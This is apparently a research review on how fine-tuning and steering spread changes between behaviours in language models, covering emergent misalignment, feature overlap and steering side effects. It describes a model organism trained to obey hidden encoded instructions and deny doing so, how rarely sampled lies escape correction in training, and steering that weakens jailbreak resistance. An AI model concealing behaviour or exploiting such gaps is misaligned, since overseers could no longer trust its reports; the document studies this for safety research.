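But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that the features that changed most in early layers concerned generic prompt structure, while recognisable categories such as manipulation, sarcasm and refusal were clearest in the middle layers. If harmful behaviour depends mostly on the middle layers, the peak in the early layers may have little to do with it.

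The second kind of evidence comes from tracking Gemma 2 2B during training. About every 50 steps, the researchers measured how far the model's activations on the eight test questions pointed along the insecure, toxic and secure features. Early in training, the insecure and toxic measures rose together, while the secure one stayed flat or fell. The number of misaligned answers rose over the same period.

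Spillover from insecure to toxic features would produce this pattern, but so would training that strengthened a common cause of both. The sizes of the increases would distinguish these explanations better than their timing. If training pushed the activations only along the insecure-code directions, a toxic feature with an overlap of 0.2 should rise about a fifth as much as the insecure one. A larger rise would mean that training was also raising the toxic features in some other way.

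The third test used feature overlap to filter training data. The researchers mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the samples whose activations lay closest to the toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the rest. The model gave 57 misaligned answers, compared with 87 after fine-tuning on the full mixture. Removing a random half resulted in 84, and removing the half that an LLM judge rated most dangerous resulted in 59.

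The filter clearly did better than random removal. It did so again in Gemma 2 9B, where it cut the count from 62 to 27, while random removal cut it to 53. But the filter beat the LLM judge by only two answers, and counts of this size typically vary by seven or eight between runs, so the two methods are indistinguishable.

The filter does not seem to have worked simply by removing the insecure code. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts insecure code, was 1.760 after the filter and 1.766 after random removal, so the two models had learned insecure code about equally well. It was 1.820 after the LLM judge's removal, which suggests that the judge discarded more insecure code. The paper does not report how many of the removed samples were insecure.

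However, the filter compares each sample's activations with the toxic directions, not one feature with another, so it does not test feature overlap. A high score may mean that the model already represents the sample as related to toxic text. Training on such samples would strengthen the toxic features even if those features were perpendicular to every feature for insecure code. The result shows that the model's internal state helps identify the harmful data, but not why that data is harmful.

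### Why closeness of meaning fits just as well

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure-code features lie near toxic ones because bad coding practices often appear beside abusive language, for instance in informal online forums. If so, the model learned the overlap from its data, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found for words that tend to appear together. Ivanov and colleagues would call the overlap structural interference if the features share dimensions because they are related. Both accounts differ from the idea that unrelated features overlap because the model has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

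The two features may also share part of their meaning. Suppose each combines a specific part with a common component, such as "careless of the consequences for others", and the specific parts are perpendicular. If the common component has length 0.46 in each direction, the cosine between them is 0.46² ≈ 0.21, which matches the measured value. Fine-tuning that strengthened the common component would then make the model more toxic, however many dimensions the model had. The cosine alone is not enough to tell this case from an accidental overlap of 0.21.

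Some evidence favours shared meaning over accidental overlap as the explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that faulty data strengthened the same categories of feature in every model tested, including features for jailbreaks, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal and empathy. Accidental overlaps should differ from one model to another. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that different narrow tasks changed a model's weights in similar directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow fault alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. None of these explanations depends on crowding, and neither does that of Wang et al., who attribute the spread to persona features.

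However, the descriptions that Minegishi and colleagues generated for eight insecure-code features are about file paths, user permissions and web technology, with no mention of harm. This makes it less obvious that insecure-code features share meaning with toxic ones, though these eight may not be the closest to the toxic features.

Li and colleagues found a problem for both explanations. They calculated a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model and compared the directions across datasets. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the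 medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. The directions should have been more alike if all faulty data pushed a model towards one harmful region. The format of the data probably explains part of the difference, because in another model the directions from bad medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a cosine similarity of only 0.46.

Minegishi and colleagues measured something like the layer formula's output overlap but not its input overlap. Li and colleagues came closer to measuring input overlap. They recorded how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average of the training prompts in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts before calculating the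 correlation and reported the best layer for each model, and both choices tend to make the correlation look stronger. Even so, it was only −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. How widely misbehaviour spreads seems to depend a good deal on which prompts resemble the training data, and you can't tell that from feature directions alone.

### An experiment that could decide

To tell whether fine-tuning spreads because of feature overlap or shared meaning, researchers would need to change how much two features interfere without changing what the model has learned. Minegishi and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

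There is a way to do it in an existing model. Take a matrix W that writes into the activations, and replace it with the product BV, where B is a fixed, invertible matrix and V is a trainable one chosen so that BV = W. The model's outputs don't change at all. But a plain gradient step now acts on V, and it changes the readout of feature j by

Δfⱼ = η (eⱼ · BBᵀδ)(h · h′),

where the layer formula without B has δ in place of BBᵀδ. The choice of B therefore sets how much a push towards one feature moves another.

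For example, suppose the insecure-code feature lies along (1, 0) and the toxic feature along (0.2, 0.98), so their overlap is 0.2. If the rows of BBᵀ are (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1), a push along (1, 0) becomes (1, −0.2), and the toxic readout changes by only 0.2 − 0.196 = 0.004. If the off-diagonal entries are 0.2 instead, the toxic readout changes by about 0.4. The insecure-code readout changes by 1 in both cases, so training can still teach the narrow task.

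The researchers would make several versions of one model, with effective overlaps such as −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and fine-tune each on insecure code until they all predict it equally well. If overlap causes the spread, the number of misaligned answers should rise steadily with overlap and be close to the secure-code level at zero. If the cause is a feature that insecure code and harmful answers both use, the number should hardly change, because later layers would still read that feature. The researchers would also need a version that changed the overlap with an unrelated feature by the same amount, and several runs of each version, since the counts vary so much between runs.

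In a small experiment of this kind, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weight gradient. This barely changed broad misalignment, which counts against the simple overlap explanation, but those directions were not Minegishi and colleagues' toxic features.

A second experiment would leave the feature geometry alone and vary what models learn to associate with insecure code. Researchers could train small models from scratch on text in which insecure code does or doesn't appear beside malicious talk, then fine-tune all of them on insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar experiment on artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version. The models trained first on a mixture of both versions, then on the aligned one, and finally on the misaligned version of a single task. For a hard task, the spread to other subjects, relative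 to the effect on the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of misaligned data in the early training increased. So what a model learns before fine-tuning affects how far a fault spreads, but this experiment did not measure overlap.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, came closest to a causal test on a real language model. They found 20 dictionary features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and undo misalignment when steered. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad financial advice while penalising any movement of these features in the harmful direction. With the strongest penalty, misaligned answers on other subjects fell from 40% to 2.8%, though 12% of answers became incoherent. When they also froze the layers after the constrained one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little loss of coherence. Penalising randomly chosen features did not have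 this effect.

The model still learned to give bad financial advice, so the narrow fault could be separated from the broad one, at least for a while. If both had depended entirely on the same features, blocking those features would have stopped both. With more training the broad misalignment gradually came back, and the evidence suggested that it now relied on other features in the same layer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't change how much any features overlapped, so their result is compatible with either explanation.

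### Honesty training that erased a hidden behaviour

The effect of harmless data matters just as much in the opposite case, where training for honesty seems to weaken concealment. In 2026, researchers tested this on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can study it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to obey encoded instructions hidden in the prompt, such as an order to answer in Polish, and to deny having done so. On new prompts, the model obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted to it less than 1% of the time.

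The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 770 short conversations. In half of them the assistant gives a wrong answer and admits it when asked, and in the other half it gives a right answer and stands by it. Afterwards the model admitted to following a hidden instruction on 59% of the prompts that contained one, and obeyed the instruction on only 8%. Honesty seems to have increased and concealment decreased, as would happen if they were opposite ends of one axis.

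A control with ordinary data showed that the honesty training had almost no effect on the hidden behaviour beyond what any further training would have had. Training on 500 samples of general chat data, with nothing about honesty in them, cut obedience from 82% to about 8%. The model forgot the behaviour quickly because it had learned it recently and the behaviour served little other purpose.

The rise in admissions is also poor evidence of honesty. After the honesty training, the model confessed on 28% of the prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Its confessions often repeated phrases from the training data that had nothing to do with hidden instructions, such as saying that its last answer was not the truth. The confessions on prompts with no hidden instruction were false, so the model had become less honest about itself on those prompts.

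Limited capacity doesn't seem to explain the forgetting. In a smaller Llama model, the researchers raised the capacity of the fine-tuning add-on to 32 times its smallest setting, and the hidden behaviour still collapsed. It also collapsed when they built it into the main weights before the honesty training. Other planted behaviours were fragile too. A model that had learned never to say the word "smile" said it in 175 of 200 tests after training on ordinary chat data. A false belief lasted somewhat better, though the share of answers expressing it still fell from 77% to 29%. A tendency to deceive that grew out of a model's original training might last longer still, and honesty training might then affect it differently.

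This bears on Wang, Treutlein and colleagues' comparison of honesty methods, which favoured fine-tuning on general anti-deception data. When the other researchers trained their organism on that data, obedience fell to 13%, and the model confessed on 52% of the prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues used the same kind of organism in one of their tests but did not report whether the hidden behaviour remained after training. Some of the honesty they measured there may have come from models that had lost the hidden behaviour.

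## Steering one behaviour and measuring the others

It is hard to tell why fine-tuning changed a second behaviour, as with the honesty training that erased a hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning can overwrite recent learning, and it changes many weights at once in a direction nobody chose. Steering adds one known direction at one layer and leaves the weights unchanged, so any change in the answers comes from that added direction and how later layers process it.

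Steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's output, which, according to *Why Steering Works* (2026), is the same as changing the layer's bias, the list of offsets it adds to every output. A gradient step on the weight matrix shifts each prompt's output by an amount that depends on how much its input overlaps with the training input, but steering shifts every prompt's output by the same amount. This makes the experiment simpler, but steering can't show how far training on some prompts would spread to others.

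### Building a cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues steered each of 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured the effect on all the others. The behaviours come from coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing, safety and general assistance, and include giving examples, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. Honesty and deception are not on the list. The closest behaviours include disclosing uncertainty and correcting a user's misconception.

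To find a direction for each behaviour, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one bringing out the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. They steered with a direction only if it reliably changed its target behaviour as intended, which left 52, 52 and 47 directions in the three models. They still measured the remaining behaviours as possible side effects.

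For each working direction, they then did the following:

1. They found the range of steering strengths over which the text stayed coherent, and chose five evenly spaced strengths within it.
2. At each strength, the model wrote four answers to each of 96 prompts. The prompts came from six sets, because a model asked to fix a function has little occasion to show empathy.
3. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
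4. For each prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, and averaged the slopes over the prompts.

The result is a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To make the rows comparable, the researchers multiplied each slope by the width of the range of steering strengths. An entry of 0.25 means that going from the lowest strength to the highest raised the score by a quarter of a point. Each model's matrix took about 128,000 answers.

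The measurements are fairly stable. Matrices built from separate halves of the prompts had a rank correlation between 0.73 and 0.86, and a second judge, from another model family, largely agreed with the first on the answers it rescored. But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the first judge's scores, only four met the standard for agreement that the team had set in advance.

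Ong and colleagues also steered in random directions. This control matters because steering in random directions turned 35% of fabricated answers into honest ones in Luikham's experiments. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, it changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. The smallest effect the experiment could detect was 0.10 to 0.12. But the control covered only six cells and one random seed, and the model may hardly use random directions. A stricter control would steer along the difference between two arbitrary groups of prompts.

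### Many side effects along a few axes

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs were coupled, meaning that steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other. On average, steering a behaviour had 22 to 33 side effects. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, though a few exceeded one point in the smallest model. The number of side effects also varied between behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected nine.

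A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. This pattern is an axis that runs from terse responses to elaborate ones, in which the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and explains the groundwork. Steering towards many different behaviours moved the model one way or the other along this axis.

The researchers also used the participation ratio to estimate how many patterns the matrix contains. The ratio equals 1 if one pattern accounts for all the variance and 5 if five patterns account for equal shares. It was between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled the entries. These figures weight every measured behaviour equally. Without equal weighting, the behaviours that move most dominate and the ratio is about 2.3.

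Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the variation in the matrix, and the axis remained when the researchers removed the judge's response to length, so it doesn't come only from the judge giving longer answers higher marks on everything. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern in the scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the list of behaviours and the judge don't produce the axis by themselves. The choice of behaviours may still contribute. Many of them, such as giving examples or naming assumptions, add something to the answer, so the directions extracted from prompts for them could all contain a component for doing more.

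Anyone who steers one behaviour and measures only one other could easily mistake movement along this axis for a special link between the two. But 43% to 50% of the significant effects lay mostly outside the axis, and at least 80% kept their sign after the axis was removed. The axis also accounted for less of the effect on safety behaviours in the Gemma models than in Qwen.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found something similar in a larger model that was acting as an agent with tools. All five steering vectors mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential, whichever trait they targeted. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had effects of 0.52 and 0.40 standard deviations on their own traits, but 1.29 on autonomy. The extra autonomy still took different forms. The autonomy vector raised code execution from none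 of the model's tool calls to 48%, while under the tool-use vector 88% of tool calls were web searches.

The size of a side effect depends more on the behaviour being measured than on the one being steered. In Ong and colleagues' matrices, the measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour explained 5% to 15%. If the same holds for deception, how easily it shifts may matter more than which disposition the developer is trying to strengthen.

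### Side effects that run in opposite directions

In 18% to 26% of mutually coupled pairs, such as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty, steering at least one of the behaviours does not move the other in the same direction. The researchers retested these pairs using the results for individual prompts and confirmed all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 they could test in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

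The cosine is the same in both directions, so it gets one effect wrong in each of these pairs. It also predicted the matrix as a whole poorly. For behaviours that the researchers left out when fitting the relationship, it explained 6% of the variation in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best similarity measure differed between models, and the researchers could identify it only after measuring the side effects.

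Overlap at one layer can still produce asymmetric effects if the direction that writes a behaviour differs from the one that reads it. Suppose behaviour A has the steering direction (1, 0) and the readout (1, −0.9), while B has the steering direction (0.6, 0.8) and the readout (0.3, 0.9). Each direction raises its own readout, by 1 and 0.9. The effect on the other readout is a dot product:

| Measure | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
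|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the steering directions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Steering | +0.3 | −0.12 |
| Gradient step on the same prompt | −0.51 | −0.51 |

The last row is for a plain gradient step, which pushes the activations along the readout direction, because that raises the readout fastest, rather than along the steering direction. A gradient step on A therefore changes B by the dot product of the two readouts. A step on B changes A by the same amount, consistent with the earlier result that a single step of plain gradient descent has equal effects both ways. In this example, steering towards A strengthens B, while training towards A weakens it.

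Asymmetric steering effects are therefore not evidence that the effects of training would spread asymmetrically. The Adam optimiser can make training asymmetric, but for a different reason. The steering results do rule out using the cosine between two steering directions as a measure of how the behaviours affect each other.

### Following the push through later layers

To do better than the cosine, Ong and colleagues estimated what later layers do to the push. They used 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, written without steering. From these they fitted a linear map W, which predicts the activations four or five layers after the steered layer, and a probe rⱼ for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from those later activations. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is then

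rⱼ · W vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the steering direction. It is a rough version of the Jacobian formula for a push that passes through later layers, with one matrix standing in for the slopes on every prompt.

For the tenth of effects that the map predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The cosine got the sign right in 66% to 75% of its own strongest predictions, and the difference between the map and the cosine was too small to distinguish from chance. So a large cosine gives some information about the sign of an effect, even though the cosine predicts little about the matrix as a whole.

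The better evidence for the map is how well it ranks all the side effects of a new steering direction. The rank correlation between the map's predictions and the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Using the probes without the map gave 0.25 to 0.34, so accounting for the later layers helped somewhat. The map still falls far short of the 0.83 to 0.91 that a perfect forecast would reach given the noise in the measurements.

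Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When the researchers replaced the map's prediction with the activation change that steering actually caused, the ranking improved only slightly in one model and not at all in the other two. When they refitted the readouts on data from steered answers, the correlation for held-out directions rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations evidently contain much of the information needed to predict side effects, but the directions that best detect a behaviour in ordinary text differ from those that determine how steering changes it. Nyoma found a similar gap between detecting lies and controlling them.

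### Side effects on safety

The behaviours in that matrix mostly concern style and helpfulness. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) focused on safety-related behaviours and compared five ways of building and applying a steering direction. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on existing benchmarks. They steered towards more harmful answers, less hallucination or less bias, and measured all the other behaviours.

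Their entanglement score is the square root of the average squared change on the benchmarks they did not target. If three such benchmarks changed by 0, 3 and 12 points, the score would be √((0 + 9 + 144)/3) ≈ 7.1, although the average change is 5. Squaring makes a single large side effect count for more than several small ones, and makes improvements count as much as deteriorations.

The extended version of *SteeringSafety*, presented at ICML 2026, covers nine safety areas and 18 datasets. Social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery, worsened by up to 76% under steering. Steering a model to stop refusing harmful requests lowered its performance on commonsense morality questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political views by up to 21% to the right in one case and 19% to the left in another.

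These are the worst cases. In the earlier version, average entanglement in the most affected area was a little over 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models, while reasoning ability changed by less than 2%. The change in political views is the most informative result about coupling, because a link that came from what the two behaviours mean should have the same sign in every model. Steering that made models answer harmful requests also had inconsistent effects on explicit bias, which became much worse in Llama and hardly changed in Qwen.

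Steering for purposes unrelated to safety can also affect safety. *Steering Externalities* reports that steering models with directions derived from harmless data, for purposes such as better structured output or reasoning, made them much easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests).

A developer might try to screen out such directions by measuring their cosine with the direction that controls refusal, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) traced changes in jailbreak success to interference with refusal, and removing the refusal component from the steering vectors reduced the disturbance but did not fully restore the model's safety. However, Ong and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between cosine with the refusal direction and the rise in refusals in all three models, and the uncertainty allowed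 at most a weak positive correlation.

Both results could be right, since Ong and colleagues measured how models respond to ordinary borderline requests, not how well they withstand deliberate attacks. The incomplete restoration suggests that some of the effect does not depend on the refusal direction. A low cosine similarity with a safety direction is not enough to show that a steering vector is safe.

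### Agreement with flattery and agreement with facts

A steering experiment can look precise when it has measured only the behaviour it was meant to reduce. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct opposite opinions on the same topic, each presented separately. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably agreeing with whatever the user says, whereas one that agrees that the Earth is round but not that it is flat is not being sycophantic.

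The steering direction was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. On sycophantic topics, the model agreed 93% of the time without steering, and steering reduced this by 89%. On established facts, it agreed with the correct statement 96% of the time, and steering reduced this by 14%. A test limited to sycophantic or false statements would have missed this drop in warranted agreement.

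An equal drop in the log-odds of agreeing doesn't explain the gap between 89% and 14%. Both kinds of agreement began at about the same level, so an equal drop would have pushed agreement with facts below 20%. General disruption doesn't explain it either, because steering in random directions produced a gap of only 7 percentage points.

Buchan found that the model represented the two kinds of agreement in clearly different subspaces, meaning that its activations varied along different sets of directions. At the steered layer, the steering direction projected almost equally onto both, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97, so greater overlap with sycophantic agreement does not explain why steering changed the two behaviours by very different amounts. He suspects that the difference arises downstream, as the push affects one word after another, or that it exists in individual attention heads and disappears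 when their outputs are added together.

The effect on facts also depended on the prompt. The sycophancy appeared when the prompt asked the model to talk like a friend and almost vanished with a neutral prompt. With the neutral prompt, a weaker version of the same steering reduced agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the friendly prompt. The size of a coupling therefore need not be a fixed property of the model. These results come from one compressed 8-billion-parameter model, and steering had too little effect in a Mistral model of similar size to repeat the test.

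Sycophantic and warranted agreement may still be separable. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that agreeing with a user's false claim and flattering the user are causally separable, and also treats genuine agreement as distinct. Buchan's direction came from comparing all agreement with all disagreement, so it was likely to capture what the two kinds share. A direction built by comparing the two kinds with each other might separate them better, but his results can't show whether it would.

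### Making the directions perpendicular

If overlap between steering directions caused the side effects, removing the overlap should remove them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried this with the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They found a steering direction for each trait in a Llama model and a Mistral model, each with about 8 billion parameters. They adjusted the five directions together until every pair was perpendicular, changing each as little as possible.

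A judge model scored the steered answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. Each figure in the table is the absolute difference in score between steering a trait up and steering it down, averaged over the five steered traits.

| Model | Directions | Change in the steered trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama | Perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Mistral | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
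| Mistral | Perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Removing the overlap reduced the side effects by only about 7% in Llama and 15% in Mistral. In both models, the most affected other trait still changed about as much as the steered trait. The last column shows the largest of four changes, which tends to exaggerate the typical side effect for both sets of directions. The perpendicular directions also produced less fluent text than an earlier study had reported for the original ones.

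Steering along either of two perpendicular directions can still move the activations in a direction they share. Suppose two steering directions are 60° apart. The direction midway between them is 30° from each, so a push of 1 along either moves the activations 0.87 along that shared direction. Rotating each outwards by 15° makes the two perpendicular with the least change. A push of 1 along either then moves the activations 0.71 along the shared direction, which is still most of the original 0.87. If several traits respond to that shared direction, each push will still change all of them.

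This is a plausible explanation for the personality result, which Bhandari and colleagues describe as movement along a broader social axis. That movement resembles the shift along the axis from elaborate to terse, and the shared push towards autonomy in the 35-billion-parameter model. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) likewise attributes the spread of safety interventions to subspaces that several behaviours share. The judge may also contribute, since it can rate a warmer answer as both more agreeable and more extraverted.

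Side effects aren't always this large. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model towards nervousness and measured the effect on carelessness, whose direction had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the nervousness direction. Carelessness also changed, but less than nervousness did. The test covered only one pair of traits, so it is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that steering stays highly targeted.

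### Links that steering misses

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that a steering vector can't. A layer's block adds its output F(x) to its input x and passes on the sum. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that fine-tuning the block's output weights changes F(x) but not x, while steering after the block acts on the sum. Training both together performed better than either alone. Fine-tuning might therefore change a behaviour without affecting competing behaviours, even if steering it would affect them, and the reverse is also possible.

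Steering can be made more like training by taking the steering direction from a fine-tuned model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) ran the same prompts through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning, averaged the differences in activations, and used the resulting vector to study broad misalignment in steered models. This vector captures the average change that training caused, but not how the change varied between prompts, which is where input overlap matters.

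Steering also measures only the links that exist in the model when it is steered. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour never brought out a second at any layer or strength tested. After fine-tuning linked the two, steering towards the first brought out the second. A matrix of side effects measured before honesty training could therefore miss a link to deception that the training creates.

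## What a whole training run does to overlap, and methods that limit the spread

Steering measures how one intervention spreads through a model whose weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights over hundreds or thousands of steps, so later steps can add to the spillover from earlier ones or undo it. Which happens depends mostly on whether the training data include examples that test the affected behaviour.

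### Spill that later steps correct

In a simple example, a model has one score for how strongly it leans towards answering one set of questions honestly, and another for how strongly it leans towards answering a different set deceptively. The gradients of the two scores have length one and an inner product of 0.6, so a step along the honesty gradient that raises the honesty score by 0.5 also raises the deception score by 0.3. Both scores start at zero, and the training targets are 1 for honesty and 0 for deception. Each step trains on the data for one score and closes half the gap between that score and its target.

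The table compares a run that alternates between the two kinds of data with a run that uses only the honesty data. A round is one step on each kind of data in the first run and one step on the honesty data in the second.

| Rounds | Honesty (both kinds of data) | Deception (both kinds of data) | Honesty (honesty data only) | Deception (honesty data only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
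| 2 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With both kinds of data, the spillover into deception grows for two rounds and then fades. The model ends up fully honest with no added deception, even though the gradients overlap just as much as before. The overlap only makes the model learn honesty more slowly. With honesty data alone, deception settles at 0.60, because once the honesty score reaches 1, its gradient is zero and both scores stop changing.

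Rare tests also reduce deception, but slowly. If the run includes one deception example in every hundred steps, that step halves the deception score but lowers honesty, and the honesty steps that restore it bring back some of the deception. Overall, one test lowers deception from 0.60 to 0.41, and it takes seven tests, or 700 steps, to bring it below 0.05.

Training is unusually likely to leave a deceptive tendency untested. To test it, the data must include situations in which the model has a reason to deceive, and the loss must penalise deception. When the loss is the negative log-probability of a training answer, the push against any other answer is proportional to the probability the model gives it, so training does little to correct a lie the model seldom tells. Reinforcement learning acts only on the answers the model produces. If the model deceives in one answer per thousand on average,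 a run that samples a thousand answers has a 37% chance of containing no deception. A lie that is sampled is penalised only if whatever assigns the rewards detects it.

Training against one kind of deception can also strengthen another. Suppose there is a second deceptive behaviour that the data never test, and its gradient overlaps with the honesty gradient by 0.6 and with the tested deception's gradient by c. Once the model satisfies both kinds of data, the untested score is 0.94(1 − c). If c is 0.5, close to the cosine that Luikham measured between instructed and spontaneous fabrication, the score is 0.47, a little below the 0.60 it would reach with no deception data. If c is 0.2, the score is 0.75, which is worse than no correction. Correcting the tested kind reduces honesty somewhat, and the extra honesty steps that restore it strengthen the untested kind again.

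The break-even value of c is 0.36, the square of 0.6. Luikham's cosine compares directions in the activations, not gradients, so it only illustrates how large c might be. The example also keeps the gradients fixed throughout the run, whereas real gradients change as the model's features move.

### Which features a long run overwrites

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, followed individual features through a long run, using a toy network that learned several tasks in sequence. A fixed random network turned a list of 50 features, most of them zero, into an input of 2,000 numbers, and a second fixed random network assigned each list to one of 25 classes. A trainable encoder compressed the input into nine numbers in one version and five in another, and a classifier predicted the class from those numbers.

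Because they had created the features, they could activate one at a time and record the encoder's response as a vector, whose length they called the feature's representation strength. To measure a feature's overlap with the others, they projected every other feature's vector onto its direction and summed the squares. They then fitted an equation for how fast a feature's strength changes, given its current strength, its overlap and the time since training first included it.

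Features lost strength fastest when they were weakly represented and heavily overlapped. Strongly represented features held steady even at high overlap, and some gained slightly, so overlap alone did not predict loss. Recently learned features were more fragile than older ones. Overlap as a whole dipped at the start of each new task and then resumed growing.

Strength may protect a feature because the same shift turns a longer vector less. If training shifts a feature's vector by 0.1 at right angles, a vector of length 0.2 turns by 27°, while one of length 2 turns by only 3°. A disposition that a model acquired over its whole original training might therefore resist spillover that would erase a recently acquired one. The hidden-instruction behaviour that training on ordinary chat data erased fits this pattern, though nobody measured how strongly that model represented it.

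The toy result is a limited guide to fine-tuning. No two tasks shared a feature, and training included stored examples from old tasks throughout, so every loss happened despite some correction. The overlap measure also grows when other features' vectors get longer, even if no angle changes, so its rise over time doesn't necessarily mean that directions moved closer together. The fitted coefficients varied between runs, but the signs of the main effects were stable.

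Wasilewski and colleagues measured the strength of features, not the network's accuracy. They analysed which features weaken, so they leave open the case that matters most for honesty training, where spillover strengthens a neighbouring feature that is not tested by the data.

### How narrow data could merge features

Fine-tuning may also create new overlap. Chen and colleagues derive this from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues by splitting its loss according to how many features are active at once. In varied text, two given features are seldom active together, so most of the loss comes from cases where only one is active, which is lowest when their directions are nearly perpendicular.

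A narrow dataset can activate both features in almost every example, like the features that always appeared together in the toy network. The network then places them at right angles if it has enough dimensions and merges them if it does not. Merging barely hurts performance on the narrow data, because that data never requires distinguishing them. It also frees a dimension, which reduces interference with the remaining features.

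The damage appears on other text. Suppose feature a lay along (1, 0) and feature b along (0, 1), and training has merged them into (0.71, 0.71). A prompt that contains only a produces (0.5, 0.5), which is half of a plus half of b. Later layers carry this false signal to the output. If its effect there is larger than the right next token's lead, the model predicts a different token.

This argument is based on the toy network's loss, but fine-tuning uses a different one. The advantage of merging over perpendicular directions also depends on how often the other features appear, because interference with them raises the loss only when they do. Most of a model's features seldom appear in narrow data, so the pressure to merge may be weak.

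To translate changes in weights into changes in features, Chen and colleagues treat each layer as linear and rewrite it as a much larger table of virtual weights, in which each feature has a row that points along its direction. Adding a little of row b to row a then turns feature a towards feature b by a known amount. They prove that any linear layer can be rewritten this way if the feature directions span the activation space.

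The proof applies to every layer, so it does not show that training changes a layer one row at a time. For a million features in 2,304 dimensions, the table of rows has 2.3 billion entries, but the layer it describes has only 5.3 million independent weights, so a real gradient step can't change one row without changing others. The theory is therefore more convincing about the effects of merging than about whether gradient steps cause it. The main experiments measure the fine-tuned models' outputs, not the angles between features before and after training.

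### Holding the data or the outputs steady

The simplest way to limit the spread is to mix general data into the fine-tuning set. This supplies the correcting steps of the two-score example and keeps the task's features from appearing together in every batch. It needs no change to the training procedure, and choosing the mixture for variety adds almost no computing time. Minegishi and colleagues instead used feature geometry to identify and remove risky examples.

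The weakness of mixing is that it can miss rare features. A feature that is active on a fraction p of tokens is missing from N independent tokens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To be 95% sure of including a one-in-a-million feature at least once, a developer needs about three million tokens. The true requirement is larger because features occur in clusters, as when a text about fraud activates the same ones repeatedly. According to Chen and colleagues, covering the rarest features would take about as much text as the original training. A single appearance would also correct little, since the two-score example needed seven appearances.

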